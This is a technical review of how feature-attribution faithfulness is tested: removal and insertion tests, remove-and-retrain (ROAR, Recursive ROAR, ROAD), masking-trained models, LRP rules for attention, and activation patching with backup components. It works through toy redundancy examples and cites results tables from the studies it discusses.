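The test does not show how redundant inputs should share credit. Suppose randomisation turned the review model into one that responds only to "film". Two methods that had produced A and B would now both give $(0, 0, 1)$, as would leave-one-out, which had given every word zero. All three attributions changed with the model, so all three methods pass.

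The analyst always compares a method's scores on one network with the same method's scores on another, and never removes a word or checks what the model does without it. Even a method that returned new random numbers each time would pass, because its two sets of scores would rarely be similar.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A more basic objection to removal tests is that the output may fall because the altered input is unlike the training data rather than because evidence is missing.

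In *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*, Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022) trained networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, ranked the 784 pixels by the gradient of the training loss, and replaced all but the top two. The networks still classified 99.5% of the images correctly when the replacement was the dataset's mean value, but only 78.7% when it was the image's minimum value.

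They also replaced the highest-ranked pixels. When they ranked pixels by gradient × input and replaced the top ones with mean values, accuracy fell to about 20%, well below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The replacement must therefore have pushed the networks toward the wrong digit as well as removing evidence.

The choice of pixels can itself reveal the correct label. Subramanian and colleagues used that label to rank pixels, and the two remaining pixels were central for a one and off-centre for a zero. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) credits an earlier test, ROAD, with showing that the shape of a deletion mask leaks information about the class.

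Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on ImageNet with 11 kinds of replacement. The ranking of methods changed greatly with the replacement under deletion but was much more stable under insertion. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, and about 80% of its score came from images that were far from even the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. The stable ranking is worrying because it may show which methods bring the image close to the training data fastest. By contrast, about 80% of the deletion score came from images fairly close to a training image.

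Redundancy makes it harder to keep test images similar to the training data. A test can lower the output by removing a few pixels from a necessary object, which leaves the image looking normal. If two objects are redundant, the test has to damage both before the output falls, which changes the image more.

An image that looks empty may also still contain evidence. Picard and colleagues found that networks confidently predicted a class for most of the replacement images, even with none of the original picture left. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimised attribution maps directly for the insertion curve and then examined the computation behind the high scores. It reports that black inputs with no content can produce high confidence.

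One reply is to fill the gap with plausible content. Picard and colleagues tested a range of replacements and found that those that removed more information also produced less familiar images. Generated content may restore the information that was removed. If a network recognises a husky by the snow around it, a generator used to replace the snow is likely to produce more snow, much as a language model may replace "great" with "excellent".

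They propose optimising an image until the activations entering the network's last layer are zero, then using that image as the replacement. This improved the trade-off on the networks they tested. But the image differs between networks, so a comparison of two networks would no longer use the same replacement.

Other approaches change how the model is trained. Retraining it on the altered inputs means they no longer fall outside its training data, but the test then applies to the new model rather than the original. Training the original model to handle missing inputs avoids this problem.

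### Models trained to accept masking

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets. They left half of the texts in each training batch complete and, in the other half, replaced a random share of the words, anywhere from none to all, with a mask token. The masking did not reduce accuracy on complete texts.

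Ordinary fine-tuning did not prepare the model for masks. On fully masked texts, it did worse than always guessing the most common class, while the model trained with masks did about as well as that guess. A statistical test on the models' internal activations also found masked texts consistently familiar only for the model trained with masks, although such a test can only detect unfamiliar inputs, not prove that inputs are familiar.

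They then masked words in order of importance and compared the drop in performance with the drop from masking random words. The table shows the area between the two curves, in percent, for film-review sentiment and for bAbI-2, a synthetic reasoning task. Higher is better, and a negative value means worse than random.

| Method | Sentiment | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 40.2 |
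| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Gradient | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient × input | −3.7 | 19.7 |

Beam search looks for the masking order that scores best on the test, so its lead is unsurprising. Leave-one-out also has an advantage because it masks words just as the test does, which is why Madsen and colleagues expected masking methods to do well. But integrated gradients matched leave-one-out on bAbI-2, so this advantage doesn't put leave-one-out ahead on every task.

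This test, like Hao's on letter strings, recomputes the scores after each round of masking so that redundancy doesn't interfere. In the three-word review, recomputing reduces the average deletion area of leave-one-out from 0.72 to 0.61.

Recomputing also removes the difference between A and B. A method that always credits just one of the remaining redundant words will credit "great" first and "loved" next, for a deletion area of 0.5, and a method that credits both gets the same result. The test is then fairer to methods that miss redundancy at first, but it no longer evaluates the single list of scores that a user would see.

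Training with masks may also change the redundancy under study. A model that often has to classify reviews with missing words may learn that any one of several phrases is enough, when it might otherwise have relied on a particular combination. Results from such a model may not carry over to one trained normally. Madsen and colleagues leave next-word prediction models to future work and expect masking support to be harder to add to them.

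*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines scores as faithful if they predict the effects of a chosen family of interventions, such as masking, within a set tolerance, and if training has prepared the model for those interventions. If the review model had learned to handle masks, all-zero scores would meet both conditions for a family containing only single-word masks. If the family also included masking "great" and "loved" together, the scores would predict no change for an intervention that lowers the output by 1. Training on masks makes each measurement more trustworthy, but the analyst still has to choose which interventions to include.

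## Faithfulness tests that retrain the model

Removal tests on an unchanged model can't separate the loss of evidence from the effect of unfamiliar inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training a new model on the altered data, so that missing pixels are something it has learned to expect. They called the procedure ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

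1. Train a model and use an attribution method to rank the features of every example, in both the training data and the test data.
2. In each example, replace the top-ranked share of features with an uninformative value, such as the dataset's mean colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training data and measure its accuracy on the altered test data.
4. Repeat with larger shares, and again with features chosen at random.

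A method passes if accuracy falls further than it does with random removal. The comparison with random removal matters because images contain so much duplicate information. After Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images, a retrained network still classified 63.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 0.5% without retraining. Accuracy on intact images was 76.7%.

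"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" compared 18 ways of scoring pixels on three image collections, using 540 altered datasets and five training runs on each. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random removal, whatever share of the pixels was removed. SmoothGrad didn't help, but two of its variants did far better than random. One squares the scores from noisy copies of the image before averaging them, and the other takes their variance. Later work traced much of the basic gradient methods' poor performance to the test itself.

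### How redundant data defeats the test

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the main problem with retraining, using a review that reads "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose an attribution ranks "great" first and "movie" second. Masking both words leaves "I really liked it", which still shows that the review is positive. A retrained model can learn to use that sentence, so its accuracy stays high and the attribution looks unfaithful, even if the original model did use "great".

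A faithful attribution can even do worse than random removal. Suppose every review has three words. The first is "great" or "awful", the second is "liked" or "hated", and the third is always "film". Both opinion words always match the label, and half of the reviews are positive. The original model reads only the first word, so a faithful attribution gives that word all the credit and the other two tie at zero. If the tie-break puts "film" second, the retrained models have these accuracies:

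| Ranking | One word masked | Two words masked |
|---|---|---|
| First word, "film", second word | 100% | 100% |
| Random order in each review | 100% | 83% |
| First word, second word, "film" | 100% | 50% |

With two words masked at random, a third of the reviews keep only "film", and the retrained model guesses half of those correctly. Masking by the faithful ranking leaves an opinion word in every review, so that ranking scores worse than random. An analyst could produce the best ranking, in the bottom row, without a model by counting how often each word matches the label.

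Hooker and colleagues recognised that accuracy might stay high because other inputs duplicate the removed ones. They recommended testing several removal levels and looking for a sharp drop in accuracy when the last copy is removed. In the three-word reviews, the last copy under the faithful ranking is removed only when no words remain, and at that point all rankings have the same accuracy.

For models that explicitly select features, such as the Lasso, they recommend masking the ignored features before retraining, so that the new model can't start using them. A neural network doesn't explicitly identify the inputs it ignores, so passing ROAR is some evidence for an attribution, but failing it is inconclusive.

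### Recomputing the ranking after each round

Madsen and colleagues proposed Recursive ROAR in 2021 to remove this ambiguity. After each round of masking, they train a new model, compute new scores from it, and mask the words that now rank highest, keeping the earlier masks. Once "great" is masked, the new model has to rely on something else, such as "liked", and a faithful method should rank that word highly. In the three-word reviews, the second round would mask the second word, and accuracy would fall to 50%.

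They checked the procedure on an artificial dataset that Hooker and colleagues had designed, with 16 features:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The hidden number $z$ determines the label, and $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are noise. The vectors $a$ and $d$ are fixed, and only four entries of $a$ are non-zero, so only four features carry information about the label. A correct ranking puts those four first, in any order. Madsen and colleagues ranked the features by the weights of a linear model. Recursive ROAR's accuracy curve was identical to the curve for a correct ranking, while ROAR's was worse.

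The four features are described as mutually redundant, but none is enough alone. The shared noise $\eta$ is typically about ten times as large as the signal, so a model has to estimate it from other features and subtract it. A linear model therefore gives weight to features with no signal, and one of these can outrank a weak informative feature. ROAR's mistake may come partly from this noise cancellation. The check shows that recomputing can repair a bad ranking for a linear model, but it is weaker evidence about neural networks.

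### Eight datasets and two architectures

The main experiment covered eight text datasets and two architectures, an LSTM with an attention layer and the language model RoBERTa. Each round masked another 10% of the words. The score is the area between the random curve and the method's curve, divided by the area between the random curve and the performance with everything masked. A higher score is better, and a negative score means the method did worse than random. The table gives the scores as percentages.

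| Dataset | Gradient, LSTM | Integrated gradients, LSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia | 1.0 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| IMDB | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SST | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| bAbI-1 | 66.1 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 48.2 |
| bAbI-2 | 66.3 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

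No method scored best in every test, and a method could pass on one architecture and fail on the other. On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, integrated gradients did worse than random for the LSTM but had the highest score for RoBERTa.

Integrated gradients used 50 gradient computations per example, so they took about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient. Madsen and colleagues concluded that the extra computation was rarely worthwhile. Integrated gradients had the higher score in six of the 16 comparisons, and four of those were on the film-review datasets, IMDB and SST.

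That verdict may depend on discarding the signs of the scores. In Madsen and colleagues' 2024 study of models trained to accept masking, integrated gradients did much better than the plain gradient when their scores kept their signs. With absolute values, the lead shrank to 1.5 points on film-review sentiment and 0.6 on bAbI-2. That study compares the Recursive ROAR results with the absolute version. Signed scores have an extra advantage on such tests, though, because masking only the words that support the correct label can push the model toward the opposite label.

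Redundancy had its clearest effect on the Diabetes data, which consists of highly repetitive hospital records averaging about 2,200 words. For both architectures, the plain gradient passed the recursive version of ROAR but not the ordinary one.

Masking 10% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time can still leave copies behind, because all the tokens in a round come from a single ranking. For RoBERTa on the Diabetes records, using integrated gradients to rank the tokens and masking 10% of them (about 51) in one round left performance at 65%. Masking only ten tokens, one at a time with retraining in between, lowered it to 55%.

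Madsen and colleagues say that the step size affects the results but not their conclusions. However, it did change which method scored best. For the LSTM with 10% steps, integrated gradients had the best score on IMDB and the worst on all three bAbI tasks. With single-token steps, it was the worst method on IMDB and among the best on bAbI. The two experiments don't cover the same range, because the single-token runs stopped after ten tokens. Even so, a ranking from either one alone would be unreliable.

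### The retrained model is a different model

Every version of ROAR scores an attribution by training a different model from the one the attribution explains. Madsen and colleagues accept that Recursive ROAR evaluates an architecture rather than a particular trained model, and their 2024 paper gives this as a reason to avoid retraining.

When inputs are redundant, a retrained model can use different inputs from the original. The original model for the three-word reviews never uses the second word. In the second round of Recursive ROAR, a method gets credit for finding that the new model does. This is correct about the new model, but it could mislead someone who wants to know whether the deployed model uses "liked".

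The recursive test also shares a weakness with the masking tests that recompute scores. A method that credits only one of two redundant words can pass, because it gives credit to the other word once the first is masked. But a user normally sees only the first list of scores, in which the other word gets no credit.

### When the mask reveals the label

Removing pixels from an image can create new evidence for the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method highlights the object, so ROAR blanks it out. The blank area shows which side the object was on, so a retrained model can still answer correctly, and the method fails the test despite having found the right pixels.

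They express the problem with mutual information $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For an altered image $x'$, a mask $M$ and a class $C$,

$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x')$$

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained model can reach. The first term on the right is the information that the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, which is what the test is meant to measure. The second is what the mask reveals about the class. The third is what the mask still adds once the altered image is known. If every removed pixel gets the same colour, a network can recover the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and everything the mask reveals about the class counts against the attribution.

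To measure the leak, they trained a network to classify images from the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10 using only the masks, with no pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy with the most revealing masks, compared with 85% for a network trained on complete images.

Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the mask harder to see by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. When missing pixels were filled with a fixed colour, removing the highest-ranked pixels first and removing the lowest-ranked first gave unrelated rankings of eight attribution methods, with a correlation of −0.01. ROAD raised the correlation to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining step, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

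Words that remain in a text can leak the label too. Madsen and colleagues computed scores for the correct label, so masking words by score might hide "bad" in negative reviews but leave it in positive ones. A retrained model could then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. They argue that this leakage can only make a method look less faithful than it is. It can still distort comparisons, since some methods may leak more than others.

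### Refinements up to 2026

Keeping the attribution out of the training data is one way to prevent the leak. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune the model once on randomly masked inputs and use it to evaluate every method. The test then removes a random part of the top-ranked features, but never more than was masked during fine-tuning. To validate the test, they added increasing amounts of noise to an attribution method and checked whether the test ranked the degraded versions correctly, which it did more reliably than earlier tests.

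Detecting noise is easier than judging how a method divides credit among inputs. If the top-ranked set consists of two redundant words and the test removes one at random, the output does not change, so the set looks unimportant.

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) trace ROAR's poor results for gradient methods partly to negative scores. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so pixels with large negative scores remain, and these often carry information about the class. For example, the pixels with negative scores in a handwritten 7 can form the shape of a 1, and a retrained network can learn to classify that shape as a 7. Cai and colleagues also argue that the value used to replace removed pixels should match the attribution method's baseline. In the 2018 experiments, integrated gradients used a black baseline,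 but removed pixels were replaced with the mean colour.

They prefer to keep the top-ranked pixels and retrain. Hooker and colleagues had tried this variant and found that it distinguished poorly between attribution methods. The table shows accuracy after retraining on a tenth of the pixels, selected by integrated gradients.

| Dataset | Random tenth | Lowest-scored tenth (ROAR) | Highest-scored tenth |
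|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.6% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 79.5% | 83.9% |
| STL-10 | 60.2% | 60.7% | 72.0% |

Integrated gradients fail when ROAR removes their top-ranked pixels and pass when the test keeps them. Cai and colleagues regard the second result as more credible because it agrees with the theory behind the method, but that assumes part of what the test is supposed to establish. Leakage could also contribute to that result, since a mask that traces the object raises accuracy, and higher accuracy counts in the method's favour when the top-ranked pixels are kept. Keeping one of two redundant inputs is enough to preserve accuracy, so redundancy doesn't cause a failure here, but the test also can't show whether a method found the other input.

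Their fastest variant freezes most of the original network and retrains only its final classification layer, which is about 100 times as fast as full retraining. This also keeps the test closer to the original model, because the frozen layers can't learn to extract information they didn't extract before. On ImageNet, integrated gradients did well with a ResNet-50 network but were almost indistinguishable from random removal with a Swin transformer.

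Song, Cha and Seo (2026) make a more basic criticism of ROAR in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They blurred each attribution map with a standard filter, which can't add information about the model. The blurred map still got a better ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, meaning that accuracy after retraining fell further. With ROAD, it scored better in 78 of 81.

Redundancy between neighbouring pixels probably explains much of this. Song and colleagues removed half of each image in a dataset of bird photographs, without using the model to choose which half. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed a single random rectangle. Scattered removal leaves neighbours that carry nearly the same information as the missing pixels, whereas a rectangle removes those neighbours too. Blurring an attribution map makes its mask more like a rectangle,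 so the mask removes more neighbouring pixels together.

This also suggests why two SmoothGrad variants did so well in 2018. Hooker and colleagues noticed that they seemed to remove whole objects, while other methods removed pixels scattered over the image. Both variants also discard signs, which fits Cai and colleagues' account. But squaring the scores without averaging over noisy copies made the basic methods only slightly better than random, so discarding signs can't explain the whole improvement.

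Researchers still use these tests. Sarpong and Commey call ROAR one of the more defensible faithfulness criteria because it controls for unfamiliar inputs, though they note that the computation it requires has limited it to small experiments. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses ROAD to compare a new method with earlier ones. Song and colleagues recommend reporting, alongside such scores, how blurry each method's maps are.

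For tabular data, *AGOP-IxG* (2026) averages the attributions over all rows and removes the same columns from every row before retraining. The pattern of missing columns then can't reveal a row's label, but duplicate columns can still distort the test. If the original model used only the temperature in Celsius, the retrained model could use the Fahrenheit column after the Celsius one was deleted. Removing both would avoid this, but the analyst would have to know they were duplicates.

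## Transformers: relevance propagation compared with removing inputs

Retraining a large model to check every attribution method is rarely practical. For transformers, the networks behind current language models, comparing a method's scores with leave-one-out scores takes less computation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* evaluates LRP this way. LRP requires much less computation than leave-one-out, so it could replace leave-one-out if the two gave similar scores. They do on a linear layer, but a transformer also contains attention layers, which are not linear.

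### Rules for products and for the softmax

For each word, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update word $j$, it multiplies that word's query by every word's key, which gives a score $Z_{ji}$ for each word $i$. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the layer uses the weights to average the values:

$$A_{ji} = \frac{e^{Z_{ji}}}{\sum_m e^{Z_{jm}}}, \qquad O_j = \sum_i A_{ji} V_i$$

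The earlier LRP rules split relevance across a sum whose weights are the same for every input. Attention weights change with the input, so LRP needs a rule for products of two changing quantities and another for the softmax.

A product needs its own rule because gradient × input can count it twice. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a query $4x$ and a key $5x$. At $x = 3$ their product is 180 and its slope is 120, so gradient × input gives 360, which has to be halved to match the product.

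AttnLRP, a version of LRP from 2024, gives half of the relevance to each factor. If each value is a single number, and we leave out the small stabilising constant, the rule for the product of weights and values is

$$R_{A_{ji}} = R_{V_i} = \frac{A_{ji} V_i}{2\,O_j}\, R_{O_j}$$

For the softmax, AttnLRP uses a straight-line approximation at the actual scores:

$$R_{Z_{ji}} = Z_{ji}\Big(R_{A_{ji}} - A_{ji} \sum_m R_{A_{jm}}\Big)$$

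It then splits the relevance of each score equally between the query and the key.

CP-LRP (2022) avoids both rules by treating the attention weights as constants. All the relevance then passes through the values, in proportion to $A_{ji} V_i$, and the queries and keys get none. The AttnLRP paper objects that this ignores how the model computes those weights.

Suppose a word attends to two redundant words, "great" and "loved", with weights of 0.5 each, and to "film" with a weight of practically 0. Their values are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. CP-LRP gives "great" and "loved" 0.5 each. AttnLRP gives each of their values 0.25 and each of their weights 0.25, but the softmax rule then multiplies each attention score by $0.25 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0$, so the half of the relevance assigned to the weights reaches no word.

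| Method | "great" | "loved" | "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Set one value to zero, with the weights fixed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Exclude one word from attention | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are forms of leave-one-out. When the analyst excludes "great" from attention, the softmax moves its weight to "loved" and the output stays at 1. CP-LRP matches the version with fixed weights, in which the weight on "loved" cannot increase to compensate.

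### Regrouping a product changes the scores

Splitting relevance equally between the two factors of every product makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* shows this with $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, where the output is 24. If the network computes $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$, then $x_3$ receives 12 and $x_1$ and $x_2$ split the other 12, so the scores are $(6, 6, 12)$. If it computes $x_1\,(x_2 x_3)$, the scores are $(12, 6, 6)$.

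Leave-one-out gives every input 24 under both groupings, because setting any input to zero makes the product zero. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values give each input 8. All three inputs are necessary, so redundancy does not cause this failure of implementation invariance.

The paper then tested trained networks that recognise handwritten digits. An attention layer without softmax can multiply queries, keys and values in either order and get the same output. The paper compared attributions for two versions with the same weights, one for each order. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of 0.79, while leave-one-out and integrated gradients each gave identical scores for both.

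AttnLRP's correlation with leave-one-out was close to zero in both versions (0.07 and −0.07). For integrated gradients it was −0.37, so a method can satisfy implementation invariance and still disagree with leave-one-out. In standard attention, the softmax comes between the two products, so they cannot be regrouped. It is therefore unclear how much the problem affects ordinary transformers.

### Agreement with leave-one-out in BERT

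The main experiment used 12-layer BERT models trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, which were short in SST and longer in IMDB. The researchers excluded one token at a time from attention and recorded the change in the predicted class's score. They also masked tokens in two orders, lowest-ranked first and highest-ranked first. A larger gap between the two results means the ranking better separates important tokens from unimportant ones.

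| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, masking gap | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, masking gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

Attention Rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores the value vectors. CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did on SST, but the two were nearly equal on IMDB. The paper describes CP-LRP as worse than AttnLRP on insertion and deletion, but in these results that is true only on SST, since CP-LRP had the larger masking gap on IMDB.

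According to the paper, AttnLRP's softmax rule causes much of the disagreement, and the problem arises in the middle and later layers. The SST results fit this explanation: holding the attention weights fixed in only the last six layers raised the correlation to 0.55, compared with 0.29 for only the first six. On IMDB, however, the correlation was slightly lower for the last six layers (0.26) than for the first six (0.29).

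Leave-one-out's masking gap on IMDB was less than half that of either LRP variant. Redundancy could explain this, because leave-one-out ranks redundant words almost arbitrarily. The test design may also have contributed, because leave-one-out scored single tokens while the IMDB masking test removed tokens in blocks of 16.

Leave-one-out gives redundant inputs a score of zero, so agreement with it can't show that a method credits them. Suppose a model adds 1 point if a review contains "great" or "loved", and another point if it contains "clever". For a review with all three words and "film", leave-one-out gives "clever" a score of 1 and the other three words 0.

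| Attribution | Scores | Correlation with leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| No credit for either redundant word | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1.00 |
| Equal split | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0 | 0.82 |
| All the credit to "great" | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.58 |

The attribution that misses half of the evidence gets a perfect score. CP-LRP's higher correlation on SST could therefore mean that it tracks necessary words better or that it gives redundant words less credit. The attention example above makes the second explanation less likely, since CP-LRP gave the redundant words more credit there than AttnLRP did. Settling the question would have required removing words in groups and comparing the results with the scores.

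### Redundancy inside attention

Edin and colleagues tested redundancy directly, but among attention scores rather than words. In what they call attention self-repair, lowering one score causes the softmax to move that score's weight to other words that carry the same information.

They also proved that gradients miss such scores. Let $g_i$ be the slope of the output with respect to the weight on word $i$. The slope with respect to that word's score is then

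$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial Z_i} = A_i \sum_k A_k\,(g_i - g_k)$$

For "great" in the earlier example, the slope is $0.5 \times [0.5 \times (1 - 1) + 0 \times (1 - 0)] = 0$. Raising the score of "great" increases its weight and reduces the weight on "loved" by the same amount, and the two effects cancel. In general, the slope is close to zero if all the words with substantial weights have the same $g$.

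To look for this in real language models, they took the most important 1% of attention weights and kept the cases in which at least two words had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal slopes. They found such cases in every input, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. They then removed the two largest scores in each case, first separately and then together. Removing both together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects.

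The same comparison works for words:

$$\big[f(x) - f(x_{N \setminus \{i,j\}})\big] - a_i - a_j$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the leave-one-out scores. For two present inputs, the result is 1 if the model computes their OR, 0 if they contribute independently, and −1 if it computes their AND. Checking every pair in a 100-word text takes 4,950 joint removals and still misses redundancy among three or more words.

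Edin and colleagues selected cases that met the conditions for self-repair, so their count shows that self-repair is common, but not how much of a model's output depends on it.

In the backward pass, their own attribution method, GIM, halves the gradient at products, treats the scaling factors in normalisation layers as constants, and recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which makes the weights more even. Suppose the score of "film" is 6 lower than those of "great" and "loved". Its weight is about 0.001 normally and 0.024 at GIM's temperature of 2. Because "film" has a different value and now has more weight, the slopes for "great" and "loved" are no longer so close to zero.

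On attention scores, this step approximated the effect of joint removal better than ordinary gradients did. Edin and colleagues caution that joint removal is the right target only if a change to the input would affect all the interacting scores together.

They also compared attribution methods on words, using seven language models and six datasets. For film reviews and the model Llama 3.1 8B, comprehensiveness was 0.34 for gradient × input, 0.41 for integrated gradients, 0.48 for DeepLIFT, 0.72 for AttnLRP and 0.71 for GIM. Leaving out GIM's temperature step changed comprehensiveness by 0.05 or less in 26 of 30 comparisons, sometimes for the better. The evidence that GIM handles redundancy therefore comes from the joint removals rather than from its faithfulness scores.

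### Components that take over for one another

Researchers also attribute outputs to a model's internal parts, such as layers or attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer). In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", and copy one component's activation from one run into the other.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction in which activations are copied between runs matters when components are redundant. Suppose components A and B feed an OR. Copying either component's activation from the altered prompt into the original run changes nothing, because the other component still produces the output. Copying either component's activation from the original prompt into the altered run restores the output. The first direction tests whether a component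 is necessary, and the second tests whether it is sufficient. For an AND, the first direction identifies both components and the second identifies neither.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how a trained language model with 7 billion parameters responds when it loses a layer. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured how much it added directly to the score of the model's top answer. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the score fell.

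For most prompts and layers, removing a layer's output lowered the score by less than the layer's direct contribution. One would expect the fall to be at least that large, since later layers may also rely on the missing output. When a middle layer was removed, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the loss, so removing a layer that added 10 to the score would lower it by only about 3.

In some cases a later attention layer contributed more than before, but this backup attention accounted for only part of the recovery. The recovery also came from late MLP layers, which process each word separately. These layers normally lower the top answer's score, and they lowered it less once an earlier layer had stopped raising it. By layer 23 of 32, this second effect accounted for almost all the compensation. It resembles negative feedback more than an OR, in which either input is enough on its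 own.

The effect also appears in individual heads. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined the task of completing sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". It reports that backup heads began to contribute when the researchers removed three heads that copy the correct name to the output.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of a head and its backup as an OR. The comparison is imperfect, because "great" and "loved" are both present in the review, while a backup head may contribute almost nothing until another head fails. Copying the backup head's activation from the original run into an altered one would then restore little, so patching in this direction, which suits an OR, could still miss the backup. An analyst has to remove the main head first and then see which other heads change.

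McGrath and colleagues ask, but do not settle, whether the responsible component is the layer that acts in the intact network or the layers that compensate after its removal. The first answer seems better for explaining the original output, since the compensating layers did little to produce it. Those layers also matter for predicting what happens if a developer deletes the main component.

Layers can also counteract each other when nothing is removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven model families. A layer's direct contribution can therefore overstate its lasting effect even without backups. They did not test redundancy.

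### Relevance patching

Activation patching requires a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, by multiplying the difference between a component's activations on the two prompts by the gradient. Relevance patching, or RelP, replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP:

$$c(n) = \big(n_{\text{altered}} - n_{\text{original}}\big) \cdot \rho_n$$

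Here $n$ is the component's activation and $\rho_n$ is the factor by which LRP multiplies an activation to get its relevance. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that hold attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does, and also hold the scaling factors in normalisation layers constant. Like attribution patching, RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

RelP and attribution patching were each compared with activation patching on 100 pairs of name-completion prompts in eight models. For the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP's improvement over attribution patching was smaller for the outputs of attention layers.

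This agreement has the same limitation as agreement with leave-one-out. The experiment copied activations from the altered prompt into the original run one component at a time, and patching in that direction misses an OR. Suppose two heads are both active on the original prompt and inactive on the altered one, and the model outputs their sum, capped at a level either head reaches alone. Activation patching gives both heads zero, and so does attribution patching, because the gradient is zero past the cap. The two methods agree exactly, and an estimate that gave each head half of the effect would count as an error.

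A second experiment came closer to testing redundancy. The researchers used RelP and integrated gradients to select groups of internal features that help the small model Pythia-70M match verbs to their subjects. They then removed each group and checked how well the rest of the model performed. Removing just a few features reduced performance drastically, so the remaining features did not contain a complete backup. RelP's groups preserved about as much of the model's performance as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten steps. Removing a group tests for backups outside it, but does not show how a method shares credit within it.

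### Comparisons from 2026

*Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) compares two LRP variants with older methods on models that take a cell's active genes as input, much as a language model takes words. A small classifier uses each model's output to predict the cell's type. The researchers masked genes in both orders and measured the gap, as in the BERT experiment. The table gives the results for three models, and higher scores are better.

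| Model | LRP, attention weights fixed | LRP, AttnLRP rule | Integrated gradients | Gradient × input | Attention Rollout | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| scGPT, blood | 4.95 | 5.14 | −1.58 | 0.27 | 0.89 | −0.01 |
| Cell2Sentence, Gemma2-2B | 1.09 | 0.95 | 0.07 | −0.12 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Cell2Sentence, Pythia-410M | 1.20 | 1.28 | 1.16 | −0.60 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

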